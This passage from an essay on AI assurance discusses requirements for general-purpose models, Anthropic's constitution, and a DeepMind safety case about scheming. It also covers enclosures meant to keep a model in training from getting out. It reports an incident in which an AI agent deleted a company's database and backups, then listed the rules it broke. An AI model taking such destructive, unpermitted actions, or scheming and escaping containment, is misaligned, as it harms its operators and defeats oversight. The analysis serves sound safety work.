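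That judgement seems right for a car in a city. Proving that a detector will find pedestrians would require a world model that describes every picture a street with a pedestrian could produce, which is about as hard as specifying "pedestrian" in pixels. A proof is much more realistic for the drone in its region, because the world model needs only motion, wind and position. AI models have recently become much better at proving that small programs meet their specifications, which should help with the verifier. A proof still can't show that the world model is true or that the safety specification includes every harm people care about.

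### What could count as requirements for a general-purpose model

A pedestrian detector is built for one task, but a large language model, which produces text in response to instructions, may help one person write a poem and another run a warehouse. Its developers don't know where people will use it, so they can't list the relevant hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds an application has to define the environment, the requirements and the hazards. Similarly, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately from the aircraft that uses it.

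*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) contrasts "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and recommends working on the latter. This recommendation is most persuasive when the use is narrow. For example, a hospital might use a language model to turn a doctor's dictation into a discharge letter. The ward can require that the drugs in the letter match the drugs in the patient's record, and an ordinary program can compare the two lists. This check addresses a real risk, since OpenAI's Whisper transcription system has inserted phrases that nobody spoke, and such errors in medical records can produce wrong lists of drugs. The comparison works however the model produced the letter, but it won't detect a misleading sentence about the patient's diet.

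The narrower question is what the model's own developers can promise to everybody. Some publish documents describing how their models should behave. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss one of these, the "constitution" that Anthropic used for Claude. When they wrote, it had a few dozen instructions, such as to prefer the response that most respects everyone's privacy, or the one that makes the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user. In training, a second AI system judged the model's responses against these instructions. The four claims can show what such a document would have to do to serve as a set of requirements.

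*Do the instructions match what people want?* Publishing the instructions helps, because users and critics can object to them. But users, the company and the public want different things, so somebody has to decide between them, as on the ward. Many of the instructions also ask for the better of two responses. This is useful in training, but it doesn't establish whether a single response is acceptable, because choosing the less harmful of two dangerous answers still follows the instruction. A tester would need a fixed limit to check each response against.

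*Are the assumptions true?* Whether a response is harmful often depends on facts that the model can't observe. A user who asks it to rewrite an essay may be improving her own English or disguising a text she copied, and the input could be the same in both cases. The developers therefore have to make assumptions about their users, which may be true of office workers but false of students in the week before exams.

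*Would following a specification produce the effects people want?* An instruction to respect privacy is about the world, while the model receives and produces text. To turn the instruction into a specification, developers would have to state which texts the model should produce in response to which others. No complete list is possible, just as no one can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian. Developers can specify narrow parts, such as never repeating a credit card number that appears in a document. Stroud's *Assurance Cases* (2026) lists a lack of complete requirements for behaviour among the challenges of assuring AI.

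Tests give some evidence of whether the trained model does what the document describes, but people choose the tests, and the model will meet many situations that nobody tried. If a second AI system also judges the results, both may misread an instruction in the same way. Asking the model about its rules also gives weak evidence, because a model can state a rule without following it. Stroud describes an incident in April 2026, reported by the founder of the company PocketOS, in which an AI programming agent deleted the company's main database and its backups with a single command. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken.

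A behaviour document is therefore more useful as a statement of intent than as a specification. It lets people argue about what a model should do, and application developers can use it to decide what to check. Bloomfield and Rushby want an external guard to enforce such rules, but admit that the guard would usually need AI to interpret the situation. Some rules, however, need no interpretation. At PocketOS, for example, an ordinary limit on the agent's permissions could have protected the backups whatever the agent had learned.

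### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers can also argue for one critical requirement at a time. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. The claim is that a model lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm this way, and the evidence comes from tests of its stealth and its awareness of its own situation. Outside experts have reviewed the safety case.

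The requirement names one harm, so developers don't have to specify good behaviour in general, and people can discuss whether that harm is the right one to rule out. The argument then depends mostly on its assumptions. The tests must cover the abilities that scheming would need, and a model that fails them must also be unable to scheme in real use, with whatever tools its users give it. The argument also holds only until models improve enough to pass the tests. Their developers then need a different argument, perhaps one about guards.

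A safety case for training would have to come earlier, because a model that can use a computer may do harm before its developers release it. One requirement might be that nothing the model does in training affects anybody outside the company. Engineers could then make the four claims about the enclosure around the model. They can specify which network connections are open, who may change them and what stops the run, and they can test the implementation by conventional means. The main assumption is that the model has no other route out of the enclosure. Engineers need to check this on the actual equipment, as Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations showed.

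A case for the enclosure supports the decision to start or continue training. It provides very little evidence that the finished model will be safe to release, since users will give the model the connections that the enclosure blocked. To decide on release, developers need new requirements that cover what people will use the model for and what it will be able to reach.
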